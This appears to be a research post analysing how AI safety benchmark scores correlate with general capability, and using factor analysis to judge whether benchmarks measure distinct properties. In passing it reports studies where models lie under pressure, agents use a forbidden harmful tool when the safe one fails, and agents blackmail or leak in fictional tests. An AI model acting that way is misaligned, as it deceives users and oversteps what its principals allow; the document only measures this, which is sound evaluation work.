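They therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation. Designers should look for safety properties that don't rise with capability and build benchmarks around those. Developers should not claim that a model is safer unless its safety has improved more than its capability alone would explain, and they should recheck the correlations as training methods change.

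I would accept the advice to report the number without accepting all of the argument about priorities.

A rank correlation doesn't measure how good the scores are. Four models with safety scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 out of 100 can show a perfect correlation with capability even though the best of them fails most of the time. If occasional failures do serious damage, waiting for scale to fix the problem may take too long.

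A benchmark's correlation with capability can also reverse as models grow. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recount in *The MASK Benchmark* that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they had picked up more human misconceptions, but still larger models later did better. A researcher who computed the correlation early on would have concluded that scale makes truthfulness worse. adamk and colleagues acknowledge this history and guess that sycophancy will follow the same pattern. They also concede that a highly correlated benchmark may fail to capture the property it is named after, in which case the property could lag behind while the score rises.

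The recommendations call for benchmarks with low capabilities correlations and training methods that produce high ones. These goals are compatible because they apply at different stages. A benchmark is most useful while the property it measures does not improve automatically with capability. If someone then finds a training method that makes the property improve with scale, the correlation rises and researchers can move on to something else. The jailbreak results show a partial shift of this kind. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated with capability at −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models, so chat training seems to have removed much of the disadvantage of being capable. A rising correlation can therefore be a sign of success, but recognising it as one requires knowing how the models were trained.

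Correlation also doesn't show how many points a benchmark score rises as capability improves. Ren and colleagues mention the slope of the line relating the two scores, and nostalgebraist, a commenter on the online summary, pointed out that once the correlation is known, the slope adds only information about the spread of the scores. Suppose two benchmarks both correlate 0.8 with capability, but models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on one and 1 point on the other. An increase of one standard deviation in capability then corresponds to 12 points on the first and 0.8 on the second, so only the first is much use for safetywashing. adamk agreed that spread was the more natural way to describe this, and added that on a benchmark with little spread, the effect of a technique aimed at safety would usually stand out against the small gains from capability.

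### Negative correlations

WMDP has the strongest correlations in the table, and they are negative. A benchmark at −0.88 is statistically as redundant as one at +0.88, because reversing the scores turns one into the other. WMDP's safety score is its accuracy reversed, so among chat models, accuracy on its biology questions correlates with general capability at +0.88. MMLU correlates at only 0.83, even though it is part of the capability score. These models' capability scores therefore predict their order on WMDP better than their order on most of the "safety" benchmarks that Ren and colleagues criticise.

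Yet *Safetywashing* describes WMDP as not prone to safetywashing, which is correct by the paper's definition because a developer cannot raise a WMDP score by making a model more capable. That criterion depends on the sign of the correlation, while redundancy depends on its size. The paper also applies its 0.40 threshold to the signed value, so MACHIAVELLI, at −0.50, counts as having a "low" correlation. Someone asking whether a new benchmark adds information should ignore the sign, and would then count the sycophancy test and all three parts of WMDP as redundant.

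A negative correlation between safety and capability may also be correct. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* gives the example of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019 that cannot help anyone design a weapon. GPT-5 might be able to, so one can reasonably judge it less safe in this respect even though it is better at nearly everything else. By that standard, the safest chat model in the study would be something like Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, because it knows very little.

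WMDP becomes informative when developers act to reduce hazardous knowledge. It is meant to measure the effect of techniques such as unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest alone. For example, six untreated models whose WMDP safety ranks are exactly opposite to their capability ranks have a correlation of −1. If the developers of the two most capable models then remove the hazardous knowledge so thoroughly that these two become the safest, the correlation rises to +0.43, even though the questions are the same. Another commenter, shash42, raised this possibility as an objection to the method, arguing that the correlations reflect the course of AI development to date more than the benchmarks themselves.

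Other negative correlations are harder to interpret, because weak models may be unable to misbehave. A model has to work out which answer a user would like before it can flatter them, and its compliance with a jailbreak counts only if the grader finds the output harmful enough. On a test of secure programming in CybersecEval2, a set of cybersecurity tests, the share of safe suggestions correlated at −0.86 with capability among chat models. Capable models may be more careless, but a model that can barely write code may also write little that is recognisably insecure. A falling score may therefore mean that the bad tendency is growing, or that it is unchanged and models have become more able to act on it. Both matter for safety, but they call for different remedies, and the correlation does not distinguish them.

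### Low correlations

Ren and colleagues state, particularly about the bias tests, that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Noise alone can produce a low correlation, as in the earlier example of a benchmark scored by coin flip.

Another possible cause is that the models' scores hardly differ. Most models scored close to 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions, so its correlation of 0.47 among chat models is based on small differences in score. MACHIAVELLI scores also varied little between models.

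A single overall score can hide large differences in how a benchmark's parts correlate with capability. HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise made-up statements, has an overall correlation with capability of 0.57 among chat models, but the correlation is 0.89 for dialogues and 0.18 for question answering. In Discrim-Eval, it is 0.34 for bias between non-binary people and men and −0.43 for bias for or against people under 60. A score that averages parts with opposite correlations could easily show a correlation near zero even if capability strongly influenced each part.

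Capability can completely determine a safety score without producing any correlation. If five models with capability scores of 1 to 5 have safety scores of 5, 3, 1, 3 and 5, the Spearman correlation is exactly 0. TruthfulQA scores first fell with scale and then rose, which suggests that U-shaped curves like this do occur. A scatter plot would reveal such a curve, so it is worth publishing one along with the correlation.

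Some low correlations are still encouraging. RuLES tests whether models follow simple rules in text-based scenarios. Among chat models, scores on the basic version had a correlation of 0.42 with capability. The correlation fell to 0.24 when users sent unrelated messages, and to 0.16 when they tried to trick the model into breaking the rules. We would expect this decline if following a rule under pressure were a separate property from understanding it. But the decline would also appear if the harder versions gave less reliable scores, so it is weak evidence until a repeat run supports it.

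### Whether arguments can predict the correlations

For most areas, Ren and colleagues list arguments for and against working on the problem, label them dubious, and then present the correlations. They conclude that such arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks merely track capability. They believe that "alignment theory", their term for abstract reasoning from large-scale risks to research priorities, has misled the field and that measurement should replace it.

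The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for the correlations themselves. Nobody in the study made predictions in advance or counted how many arguments turned out right or wrong. Several of the listed arguments fit the results. One is that most truthfulness benchmarks mainly measure accuracy, which fits TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81. Another is that people prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them makes it generally smarter, which fits MT-Bench's 0.79. A third compares AI systems to sociopaths, who may know what is right without being inclined to do it. That matches the gap between ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and MACHIAVELLI, a test of conduct. The study omits the arguments for WMDP because the correlation is "obviously" negative, which is also a successful prediction from reasoning alone.

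Arguments about whole areas predicted the correlations less well. The argument that smarter AIs will be more moral holds for ETHICS but not for MACHIAVELLI. The claim that robustness concerns rare cases, and so differs from general ability, applies equally to ANLI and jailbreaks, but their correlations with capability are 0.82 and −0.31. Someone who read the questions and the scoring rule might have guessed much better than someone reasoning about "robustness" in general. The study did not test this, and its results don't rule it out. Either way, computing the correlation takes little extra work once the models have been run, so there is little reason to guess.

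### How far the results depend on the models

The conference version of the study used 24 base models and 22 chat models, with fourteen capability benchmarks instead of the longer version's twelve. Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of which results are stable. Among chat models, the high correlations changed little. ETHICS has a correlation of 0.82 in the longer version and 0.80 in the conference version, and WMDP as a whole has −0.89 and −0.86. One of the low correlations, for the ambiguous questions in BBQ, changed sign, from −0.37 in the longer version to +0.29 in the conference version. Ren and colleagues warn that the correlations depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks.

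This dependence makes the method open to manipulation. shash42 noted that a benchmark's designers could lower its capabilities correlation by including more models that had received special safety training. The correlation can also be skewed unintentionally, because later models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work. adamk accepted that the correlations show no causal link and may not persist in more capable models or in models trained with new safety techniques. He replied that they are a practical first step towards identifying which problems will remain as models scale, and that the method makes most sense within a single class of models trained in similar ways, or even a single family.

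Restricting the comparison to one model family would deal with much of the objection, because it keeps the training recipe roughly constant, but it leaves very few points to correlate. The largest family in the study, Qwen-1.5, had eight chat models, and many developers release only two or three sizes.

### Benchmarks that report their own correlation

Some later benchmark papers include figures of this kind. *The MASK Benchmark*, which shares several authors with the 2024 study, tests whether models contradict their own beliefs when pressed to lie. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Measuring the two separately worked, since both pass for "truthfulness" elsewhere but here they moved in opposite directions. Honesty still correlates with scale, though part of the negative correlation could come from the scoring. A model with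 no consistent belief about a question cannot be scored as lying about it, and weaker models probably lack such beliefs more often.

*PropensityBench* (2025) gives an AI agent a task along with a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one. The safe tool always returns an error, and increasingly urgent messages press the agent to finish. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the harmful tool, which averaged 46.9% under pressure. Safety on this benchmark had a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 with models' ratings on LMArena, the current name of Chatbot Arena. The correlation is low partly because the harmful tool requires no inputs, so using it takes no skill. But LMArena ratings come from users' votes, which are only a rough measure of capability. In the 2024 study, Chatbot Arena had a correlation of just 0.62 with the capability score, so a fuller measure might give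 a different result.

A benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend heavily on how capability is measured. *SimBench* (2025), which is not a safety benchmark, tests how well language models simulate human behaviour. Its scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but 0.71 with Chatbot Arena and 0.48 with a set of competition mathematics problems. By choosing which of these to report, a designer could describe the same benchmark as nearly redundant or as fairly distinct.

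A shared index would remove some of that freedom. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of forecasting in simulated worlds, reports a rank correlation of 0.63 with the Epoch Capabilities Index at its shortest forecasting horizon. The paper counts this in the benchmark's favour, since good forecasting ought to require general ability, and notes that an established forecasting benchmark has a similar correlation of 0.68. If a safety benchmark had the same correlation of 0.63, its designers would have to explain why the property they care about should rise with capability and what their test adds to a capability score.

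## Factor analysis of benchmark suites

A capabilities correlation compares one benchmark with one score, so it treats capability as a single thing. Factor analysis estimates how many unobserved variables, called factors, are needed to explain the correlations among all the benchmarks in a suite. A safety benchmark that measures something distinct should depend on a factor that the capability benchmarks don't share. Researchers who have applied factor analysis to capability benchmarks have found between one and eight factors, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they did the analysis.

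### The common-factor model

The model treats each standardised score as a weighted sum of factors, plus a part that belongs to that benchmark alone:

$$z_{ij} = \sum_f \lambda_{jf}\,\theta_{if} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$\theta_{if}$ is model i's position on factor f, $\lambda_{jf}$ is the loading, or the strength of the link between that factor and benchmark j, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the unique part. Two benchmarks correlate only because they share factors. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between benchmarks j and k is $\sum_f \lambda_{jf}\lambda_{kf}$. A benchmark's squared loadings add up to its communality, the share of its variance that the factors explain.

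The unique part contains noise, but also any skill or tendency that no other benchmark in the suite tests. Even if the only honesty benchmark in a suite of mathematics and coding tests measured honesty very well, factor analysis would group what it measured with the noise. A property can appear as a factor only if several benchmarks measure it, which is one reason to analyse safety tests in groups.

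Unlike factor analysis, PCA does not separate the variance unique to each test from the variance the tests share. In the earlier suite of two mathematics tests and a coding test, the mathematics tests correlate 0.8 with each other and 0.5 with coding. One factor with loadings of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.56 reproduces all three correlations exactly and leaves 69% of the variance in coding unexplained. The first principal component has loadings of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.75 on the same scale. These imply a correlation of 0.68 between mathematics and coding, which is too high because the component also accounts for some of the variance unique to coding.

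The gap shrinks as suites grow. In the earlier example of twelve benchmarks that all correlate 0.675, a single factor explains 67.5% of the variance, close to the first component's 70.2%. But Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied both methods to 60 models' scores on 44 tasks and found that, beyond the first, the components often looked quite unlike the factors. They argue for factor analysis partly because the average of their factor scores correlated 0.73 with Chatbot Arena ratings across 13 models, compared with 0.28 for the components. A plain average of the task scores correlated 0.86, however, so this comparison gives little support to either method.

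### Deciding how many factors to keep

A suite of b benchmarks has b principal components, most of which are noise. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to b.

Under Kaiser's rule, the analyst keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should explain more variance than a single benchmark does. A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst looks for the bend where the steep drop levels off. Horn's parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those of random data. The analyst shuffles each benchmark's scores across models separately, which removes the correlations between benchmarks but keeps the scores, then recomputes the eigenvalues and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst keeps a component if its eigenvalue is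 higher than, say, 95% of the eigenvalues of the same rank from the shuffled data.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a case where the rules lead to different results. With nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep that factor, but it falls below the 1.92 threshold from shuffled data. The threshold for the first eigenvalue was 2.91, or 48% of the variance, so in a table this small, unrelated scores can produce a "general factor" that large.

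Kaiser's rule also keeps too many factors when there are nearly as many benchmarks as models. In a table of pure noise with 60 models and 44 benchmarks, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would exceed 1.

Parallel analysis can miss a real second factor when the first is large. In Krakauer's main analysis, of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 4.50, which left 0.50 for the other four combined. The threshold for the second was 1.48, so no second factor could have passed. A fairer test would be whether the observed second eigenvalue is larger than the second eigenvalues of data simulated with only one factor.

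### Rotation and the bifactor model

Even after fixing the number of factors, the data don't determine what the factors are. Take two mathematics tests and two coding tests. Tests of the same subject correlate 0.65 with each other, and tests of different subjects correlate 0.33. Each row of this table reproduces those correlations:

| Description | Loadings of mathematics tests | Loadings of coding tests |
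|---|---|---|
| General factor and a contrast | 0.70 general, 0.40 contrast | 0.70 general, −0.40 contrast |
| Two uncorrelated skills | 0.78 mathematics, 0.21 coding | 0.21 mathematics, 0.78 coding |
| Two skills that correlate 0.51 | 0.81 mathematics | 0.81 coding |
| Bifactor | 0.57 general, 0.57 mathematics | 0.57 general, 0.57 coding |

Moving between the first three rows is called rotation. An orthogonal rotation such as varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated and is designed to give each benchmark a few large loadings and many small ones. An oblique rotation such as oblimin lets the factors correlate. The last row is a bifactor model, in which every benchmark loads on one general factor and on a narrower factor for its group.

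The general factor is clearly visible in the first and last rows and absent from the second. In the third, it appears as a correlation between two skills. Two analysts with identical data and equally good fits may therefore describe their results differently, one as "two distinct abilities" and the other as "a general ability plus specialisms". So a claim that a benchmark loads on its own factor means little until we know how strongly that factor correlates with the others.

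### What the studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public test suite. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They used the Hull method, which weighs improvement in fit against the number of factors added, and got three factors. After an oblique rotation, they named these comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Together they explained 82% of the variance. The factor model fitted somewhat poorly, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few language models, but a Bayesian analysis grouped the tasks in much the same way.

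BBQ and TruthfulQA loaded on the reasoning factor alongside school mathematics, and BBQ correlated 0.97 with the mathematics test GSM8K. However, the reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of one model, so any task on which they were far ahead would have loaded on it. These two, the largest InstructGPT models, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the factor, while the next model scored 1.04. They account for 78% of the variance in the factor scores.

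Better evidence for more than one factor comes from how the factors relate to training. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse on language modelling (−0.50), which a single capability couldn't explain. Comprehension looks more like general capability, and Kearns notes that it correlates most strongly with the other factors and with model size.

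Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much bigger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face. Many were near-copies of each other, so they removed models with similar scores or names, which left 591. Looser filters that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models gave much the same results. They picked twelve tests to represent four abilities known from human intelligence research: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge.

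The twelve tests correlated 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The four abilities did not form four separate factors. The only narrower factor combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. Several of the tests were sections of MMLU, so a shared question format may have contributed to the correlations.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. In bifactor terms, general capability would account for about 68% of a typical benchmark's variance and its category for another 11%. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so the exact split is unreliable.

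When Epoch AI ran PCA on the data behind its capabilities index, the first component captured about half the variance. The second was borderline in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights on video and image tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The researcher who found it interpreted a high score as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, and a colleague who looked at the scores said the component measured how much a model resembled Claude.

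Factor analysis was designed to study people, who are more or less independent cases. Models from one developer share data, training methods and commercial priorities, so a factor may reflect that developer's practices. "Claudiness" may well be a real difference, but the evidence for it comes from fewer independent cases than there are models.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, chosen from those that more than 100 models had taken. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading on this factor above 0.76.

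Maimon and colleagues extracted eight factors from the scores of 60 models, using Kaiser's rule and requiring the factors to explain 85% of the variance. The eight included general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist question answering and "social and ethical judgment". Refitting with 30% of the models removed gave much the same factors, while using six or seven factors merged or lost some of them. The pattern is therefore stable in this table of scores, but it may still contain more factors than are needed to explain the data. Some of the factors are also weakly defined. The largest positive loadings on social and ethical judgment were 0.38, for a test of recognising toxic comments, and 0.33, for MMLU. The factor's name came from language models' summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings, and I would not take it as evidence that an ethical ability exists.

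The same study counts a benchmark as more redundant if it correlates above 0.90 with another, if the other benchmarks together predict over 80% of its variance, or if adding it barely changes the factors. A benchmark counts as more novel if its loadings are all low or the factors reproduce its scores badly, which would also be true of a benchmark whose scores were mostly noise. By these criteria, two sentiment tests were redundant, while TruthfulQA and GPQA were novel. Yet TruthfulQA and GPQA both correlated at around 0.8 with general capability in the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested. A benchmark can therefore be novel relative to a set of eight factors and still rank models much as a capability score does.

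Krakauer studied how the general factor changes over time, using a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks with 42% of the scores filled in. Among the 19 models with scores on all of five main benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance. Because later models tend to be better at everything, Krakauer then removed each benchmark's linear trend over release date, and the share fell to 77%. Improvement over time therefore explains only part of the general factor.

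The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. The first component captured 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers starting to specialise. But each figure comes from only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could produce a gap of that size. Krakauer says the small sample is a reason to treat the results as provisional.

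Krakauer also removes the first component and correlates the residuals. Their average correlation is −0.24, which follows almost entirely from arithmetic and so is weak evidence for the trade-offs between skills that Krakauer infers from it. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the component, so each model's residuals sum to about zero, and a model that is above expectation on one benchmark has to be below on others. Five sets of residuals with equal variance that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4. The pattern around that average is informative. Residuals for competition mathematics and graduate science correlate at +0.59, and those for school arithmetic and coding at +0.53, which suggests two clusters beneath the general factor.

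### Why the counts differ

Some of the disagreement is only about presentation. Burnell and colleagues concluded that capabilities are "not monolithic", and their largest factor explained 33% of the variance. But they calculated that figure after rotation, which spreads a general factor across the others. The average correlation of 0.56 implies that an unrotated first component would have captured at least 58%, a little more than in Epoch AI's data. They could therefore have reported the same scores as evidence of one dominant dimension.

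The number of factors also depends on the retention rule. With a target of 85% of the variance, an analyst must keep adding factors until they reach it, however small each one is. A single factor explained 75% of the variance in the ten benchmarks of Haznitrama and colleagues, so an 85% target would have required at least one more. Parallel analysis tends to retain only one factor when the first is dominant.

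The choice of tests may matter most in determining which factors an analysis finds. Four of the tasks in Burnell and colleagues' study measured how well a model assigns probabilities to text, and those four made up the language modelling factor, which disappears without them. Maimon and colleagues included many older tasks, such as detecting paraphrases and summarising news, which give small differences between models more chances to appear as factors. The ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis were all chosen by the firm as measures of intelligence or practical capability. An analysis can find a factor only if the suite includes enough tests of it, so a single factor in a suite without safety tests is not evidence about whether safety is a separate factor.

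More factors also require more data. The IRT formula behind the ECI extends naturally to several abilities:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{bk} C_{mk} - D_b\Big)$$

Each model now has several capabilities $C_{mk}$, and each benchmark has a separate slope $\alpha_{bk}$ for each capability. A 2026 extension of the ECI uses four axes, roughly covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores better than a single axis does. But only 6% of the table's cells had scores, and repeated fits produced different axes until two assumptions were added. The first was that human experts are at least as good as less expert people at every skill, and the second was that new models in a product line tend to improve on earlier ones. The fourth axis also partly reflects when models were released, since nobody had run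 its most typical benchmarks on models from later than mid-2024.

### A creativity factor

*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) explicitly claims to measure something other than general capability. The researchers ran 83 models on 67 existing text datasets for creativity and averaged the results into six domains, including humour, storytelling and figurative language. They found one factor that accounted for 81.5% of the variance. They describe this factor as related to reasoning and knowledge but separable from them.

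The averaging explains some of that 81.5%. If individual datasets correlate only 0.4 with each other, two averages of ten datasets each will correlate 0.87, because what is unique to each dataset mostly averages out. The 81.5% therefore can't be compared with a share computed from single benchmarks.

To test whether the factor is just reasoning, Beaty and colleagues gave the models letter-string analogies, which are puzzles about how one string of letters changes into another. They scrambled the alphabet so that memory would be little help. They then removed the part of each domain score that the analogy scores predicted and repeated the factor analysis. One factor remained, and it accounted for 76.8% of the variance.

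We can work out what would have happened if the "creativity" factor were nothing but general capability. A share of 81.5% across six domains implies that the domains correlate about 0.78 with each other, and so have loadings of about 0.88. The analogies correlated 0.55 with the overall creativity score, so they should correlate about 0.88 × 0.55 = 0.49 with each domain. Holding a third variable constant that correlates c with both of two scores changes their correlation from r to

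$$\frac{r - c^2}{1 - c^2}$$

With r = 0.78 and c = 0.49, the partial correlation between domains is 0.71, and six domains that correlate 0.71 have a first component with 76% of the variance. Beaty and colleagues found almost exactly this. Controlling for one narrow reasoning test would have given the same result whether the factor was creativity or capability, because the test captures too little of capability to remove it. Westfall and Yarkoni described this problem of imperfect controls.

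Artificial Analysis's composite index was available as a stronger control; it correlated 0.77 with the creativity score across 74 models. Running the same calculation with that index leaves about 66%, still a dominant factor. The survival of a factor is therefore the wrong test, because the factor would vanish only if the control captured nearly everything the domains have in common.

Two broad composites of the same capability should correlate more strongly than 0.77, since averaging many tests removes most of the noise. So the creativity score probably reflects something that the index doesn't. This could be creativity, or it could be an effect of the grading, because language models graded 24 of the benchmarks and may all score certain styles higher. One finding counts against the grading explanation. Beaty and colleagues found that datasets scored by formula also produced a single factor,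 which explained 73.6% of the variance.

Some outside evidence also supports the creativity scores. Models with higher scores agreed more closely with human ratings of 1,862 creative responses, and the partial correlation was 0.34 after controlling for performance on reasoning and knowledge tests. I find this more persuasive than the factor analysis, although it depends on the same kind of imperfect control.

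Haznitrama and colleagues similarly present their own benchmark, which adapts three psychological tests of reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility, as both a good predictor of general capability and a measure of distinct abilities. Its overall score correlated 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, but they tested only ten models, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. Distinct abilities could explain much of the variation in the overall score if the true correlation is near 0.50, but almost none if it is near 0.97.

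### Deep and contingent explanations

None of these studies shows whether the general factor comes from one underlying ability (Epoch AI's "deep" world) or from developers' separate work on many abilities (its "contingent" world). Psychologists had a similar argument about human test scores. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general intelligence made the scores correlate. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916, as Krakauer recounts, that overlap between the tests could produce the same correlations.

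As a numerical example of Thomson's idea, suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 700 of them. Any two tests will share about 490 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 490 / 700 = 0.7. Factor analysis would find one strong general factor, with a loading of about 0.84 on every test, even though no single ability causes it.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators don't need to settle this, because they can measure how well a model does across a wide range of tasks without assuming that any one trait is responsible. That is reasonable for ranking current models. But which explanation is right matters for predicting how scores on a benchmark will change when nobody is trying to raise them.

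The history of AI offers examples of both. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained to predict ordinary web text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on specialised training data also supports this view, but the evidence is inconclusive because skills learned from that data might still transfer to other tasks.

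Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they weren't trained for. If general capability is a deep property of models, their scores should still follow it. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks count as unusual. Published benchmarks are also a biased sample, because tests the best models do badly on get more attention than tests they pass.

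Experiments on training would be more direct than either. A researcher could train a model further on mathematics alone and see whether its scores on law or medicine change. Or they could train models of increasing size on the same data, with no extra work on the property in question, and see whether that property improves. The second experiment matters more for a safety benchmark that correlates strongly with capability. If the score rises with size alone, it should keep rising even if developers neglect safety, but if it rises only when developers do safety training, the correlation could disappear if they stop.

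## What can inflate or hide a correlation

Few outside researchers can afford training experiments like these, so the usual evidence about a new benchmark is still the correlation between its scores and general capability scores across released models. This correlation can be misleadingly high when something else raises both scores, or misleadingly low when either score is noisy or the models are too alike.

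### Model size and release date

Larger models do better on nearly every test, and so do newer ones. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly even if they have nothing in common except that both improve with size or date. The partial correlation from the creativity example can correct for this. Its general form, for scores x and y and a third variable z, is:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

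If an honesty test and a robustness test correlate 0.6 with each other, and each correlates 0.7 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22. Most of the agreement between the two tests therefore came from capability. The same method can control for the logarithm of model size or the release date instead.

A partial correlation can be negative when the raw one is positive. If two benchmarks correlate 0.3 with each other, and 0.8 and 0.6 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is −0.38. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind between a mathematics benchmark and a multi-step reasoning benchmark on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The partial correlation was negative, but the raw correlation was positive in every subset of models. Models that were better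 at one benchmark were usually better at the other too, so the negative partial correlation isn't evidence of an ordinary trade-off.

Kearns used the same leaderboard to find out how much of the correlation between tests comes from model size. Across 4,395 models, scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles such as counting objects, spotting sarcasm and following a chain of swaps, had an average rank correlation of 0.64. For each part, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The average correlation between the remainders was 0.48.

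The partial-correlation formula predicts a drop of about that much if model size explains 31% of the variance in each part. In Kearns's fits, model size explained between 12% and 52%. Three-quarters of the original correlation remained, so model size doesn't explain most of it.

Kearns then built what he calls the structured capabilities model. Ordinary factor analysis has no place for size, so a factor may end up standing in for it. When he ran one on these scores, a single factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and a curve based on size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. In his alternative, size influences several capabilities, and the capabilities produce the scores:

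$$\text{capability}_{ki} = w_k \log n_i + \varepsilon_{ki}$$

Here $n_i$ is model i's parameter count, $w_k$ is the effect of size on capability k, and $\varepsilon_{ki}$ is the part of model i's capability k that size doesn't explain. A logistic curve then maps a weighted sum of capabilities plus noise to each score. The three largest factors in this version accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They roughly matched simple counting and parsing, tasks that need some grasp of meaning, and multi-step tracking.

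Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusory proxy for model size, but his own results make this doubtful. A version with the logistic curve but without size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the shape of the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. If larger models are more capable, a good measure of general capability should also increase with size.

Kearns's model predicted scores more accurately than the alternatives, but not by a convincing margin. He held out each of the benchmark's 19 parts in turn and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest-scoring 80% of AI models to learn how those capabilities related to the held-out part, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. His model beat the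 principal components method on 12 of the 19 parts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap in average error came from one part, a puzzle about sequences of events.

Developers of the leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so a correlation between scores and model size can depend on estimates. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, compared 17 models' scores with their sizes, using estimated sizes for three proprietary models. Without those three, none of the correlations with size was statistically significant.

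Zhu adjusted for release date instead because release dates are public. But newer models have better data and training methods, so subtracting the trend over time also subtracts real progress. Suppose every developer adopts a technique in 2025 that makes models more honest. Honesty scores would rise with release date, and the adjustment would remove the gain. The adjusted correlation shows only whether, among models of the same age, the more capable ones also tend to be more honest. That is useful to someone choosing between current models, but it can't show whether models have become more honest over the years.

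Without adjustment for release date, a long time span can by itself produce a high correlation. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with sparse data over a wide range of dates will correlate more highly, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. For example, suppose a sample has equal numbers of models from 2023 and 2026. Within each year, two tests are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 5 points, but the later models average 20 points higher on both. The difference between years adds 100 to each test's variance, and differences within years add 25. The overall correlation is therefore 100 / 125 = 0.8, even though the correlation within each year is zero.

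### Noise in the scores

Reliability is the share of the variance in a test's scores that is not random error. A test of reliability 1 would rank the models identically every time, and a coin flip has a reliability of 0. Noise lowers the correlation between two tests, an effect called attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \,\text{rel}_y}$$

Low reliability can make a benchmark that is nearly a pure capability test look fairly distinct from capability. For example, if a safety benchmark has a true correlation of 0.9 with capability but a reliability of only 0.4, and the capability score has a reliability of 0.95, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √(0.4 × 0.95), or 0.55.

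The cheapest check is to split the questions into two random halves and correlate the models' scores on them. Each half is shorter than the full test, so the result understates the full test's reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for length:

$$\text{rel}_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

where r is the reliability of the test as it stands and k is how many times longer it becomes. For two halves, k is 2. The same formula implies that a benchmark with a reliability of 0.4 would need six times as many questions of the same kind to reach 0.8.

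Wang and colleagues ran this check on several safety tests for AI agents. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, the halves correlated at 0.93, giving a reliability of 0.96 from only 44 tasks. On a test of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, the two scenarios correlated at only 0.54, giving a reliability of 0.70.

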